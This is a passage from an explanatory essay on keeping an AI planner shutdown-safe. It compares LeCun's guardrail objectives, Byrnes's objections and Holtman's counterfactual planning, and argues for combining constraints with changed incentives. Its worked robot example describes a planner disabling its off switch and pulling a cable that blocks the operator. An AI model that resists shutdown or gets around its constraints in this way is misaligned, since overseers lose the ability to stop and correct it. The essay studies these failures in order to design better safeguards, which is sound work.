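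| Priority-ordered objectives | Interference costs more than the task can repay | How each action changes the switch, in every situation | The model misses an effect, or a human approves it by mistake |
| Human power | A working pause button gives people more choice | How people act for every goal they might have | People pause the robot often, or depend on it heavily |

### "Safe by construction"

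The choice between constraints and incentives is also part of a wider dispute about how to build advanced AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and executive chairman of the company AMI Labs, wants AI systems to be planners of the kind described here. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, gives the design two kinds of objective. The task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail objectives are fixed terms that the program applies to every predicted state along the way:

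total cost = task cost(final state) + guardrail cost(*s*₁) + guardrail cost(*s*₂) + …

The program searches for the actions with the lowest total. LeCun says this is identical to model predictive control and concludes that guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction".

LeCun restated the position in a February 2026 reply to Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). LeCun wrote that AI systems should be able to do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, and must by construction obey their guardrails. Bengio argues instead that advanced AI should be more like a predictive model of the world than an agent with goals. For the delivery robot, that would mean keeping the world model and discarding the planner, which would remove both the incentive to avoid shutdown and the robot's ability to act.

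The 2024 slides add guardrail terms to a cost, which makes them penalties rather than hard constraints. The 2026 reply instead calls them constraints that the system must obey.

Even then, a successful search guarantees only that every predicted state in the chosen plan satisfies the guardrails. The real states may still violate them if the world model is wrong, and LeCun's slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems.

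A second difficulty follows from how LeCun wants these models to learn. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that the model should discard details it cannot predict, and that higher levels of a hierarchy should discard more so that they can predict further ahead. The 2024 design puts guardrails at every level, but a guardrail can check only what its level represents. A high-level plan such as "take the parcel through the corridor" may not represent a button on the corridor floor. The lowest level may represent the button, but it predicts only a few steps ahead, and by then the higher level has already chosen the corridor.

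### Who writes the guardrails?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that LeCun's architecture leaves a hard technical alignment problem unsolved: finding guardrail terms that produce the intended behaviour. Making the terms fixed is easy, but LeCun's proposal contains little detail on what they should be.

Designers can write some terms by hand, such as a minimum distance from a button, but they would have to learn others from examples, perhaps by asking people to label video clips as acceptable or not. A network trained this way has to classify situations unlike any of its clips, including plans that the search selected because the network wrongly rates them as harmless. Freezing the network's weights protects it from tampering, but the search can still find such plans. Freezing also creates a maintenance problem if the guardrail takes latents as input. After engineers retrain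 the world model, the same latent values may represent a different situation, which the unchanged guardrail will misclassify.

The essay *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* is the most direct answer to Byrnes. It proposes changes to H-JEPA, the hierarchical version of LeCun's architecture, that might meet the objections. For plans that exploit errors in the system's own evaluation, however, the essay offers only responses, "but not 'solutions'". One is to rely on predictive scientific theories rather than intuitive guesses. The other is to keep all the agents involved, human and artificial, in continual agreement about those theories and to deal with disagreements early. The essay adds that people have not solved this problem in themselves either.

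The first response is sensible where a good theory exists. A measured formula for radio range is harder to exploit than a network's estimate of whether the robot is out of range. This response helps much less with determining whether an operator is paying attention, because nobody has a comparable formula for that.

LeCun and Byrnes disagree about how hard it is to define a machine's goals and guardrails. The Decoder reports LeCun's view that machines will one day have a form of morality, and that its alignment will depend on how people write those definitions. Byrnes would presumably accept that. LeCun compares writing objectives to making laws, and expects trial and error in sandboxed systems to solve the rest. For an off switch, Byrnes has the stronger argument so far. The delivery example has only one robot and one button, yet each of the four candidate constraints still allowed some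 way around the operator. Trial and error can improve the definitions, but it works best when a failed trial leaves the operator in control.

### Using both

The main reason to combine a constraint with a changed incentive is that they have different weaknesses. Designers can inspect a constraint, run it on recorded cases and count its errors. Testing whether a planner has any remaining reason to interfere with shutdown is much harder, since that reason might appear only in a situation nobody has tried. But if designers rely on a constraint alone, the planner still gains whenever the constraint fails to block interference.

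Suppose the search finds a route over the button that the constraint wrongly allows. With the stop still in the model, that plan scores 39 against 21.5 for the best alternative, so the robot disables its switch. With counterfactual planning, the best alternative scores 43, so the planner rejects the route over the button. The constraint is just as error-prone, but its mistake no longer leads the robot to disable the switch.

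The constraint in turn covers cases that counterfactual planning misses. It can forbid pulling out the cable that blocks the doorway, which a counterfactual planner would still do because it helps with the task. It can also require the robot to be able to halt safely at every step. A planner that computes its plans as if nobody will ever stop the robot has no reason to avoid situations where a halt would be unsafe, such as standing in a fire exit or being halfway through lifting a heavy box.

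But the two methods need different forecasts. The planner scores each plan in a model where the stop command does nothing. A constraint that the stop command must work would reject every plan in that model, so it has to be checked in the unedited model. The program must therefore simulate each candidate twice, or at least check the best candidates in the unedited model before the robot acts. If a failed check makes the robot halt, the designers should leave that halt out of the scores too. Otherwise, plans that avoid the check would score higher.

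The combination also makes it more informative when the constraint blocks a plan. With an ordinary planner, the constraint blocks the route over the button on every delivery, which shows only that the planner is working normally. With counterfactual planning, interfering plans should rarely rank first. If the constraint starts blocking the top-ranked plan, the edit has probably failed or the task gives the robot some other reason to interfere, and engineers can investigate before the constraint fails.

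Holtman recommends this kind of redundancy because no known method can bring the risk to zero and several layers are unlikely to fail at the same time. The second reason depends on the layers failing independently. If traces of the stop restore the incentive in 5% of situations and the constraint allows interfering plans in 2%, independent failures would coincide in 0.1% of situations. If the same gap in the world model causes both failures, they could coincide in up to 2% of situations, which would make the two layers together no safer than the constraint alone.

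The cable in the doorway is such a case. If the world model represents it as an ordinary obstacle, the planner chooses a trip of five steps over one of seven, and the constraint allows the plan because it appears to have nothing to do with the switch. The robot then pulls out the cable, even though it has no incentive to avoid shutdown. A separate encoder for the constraint would make it less likely that the planner and the constraint share this mistake, provided the encoder's training included such a cable.
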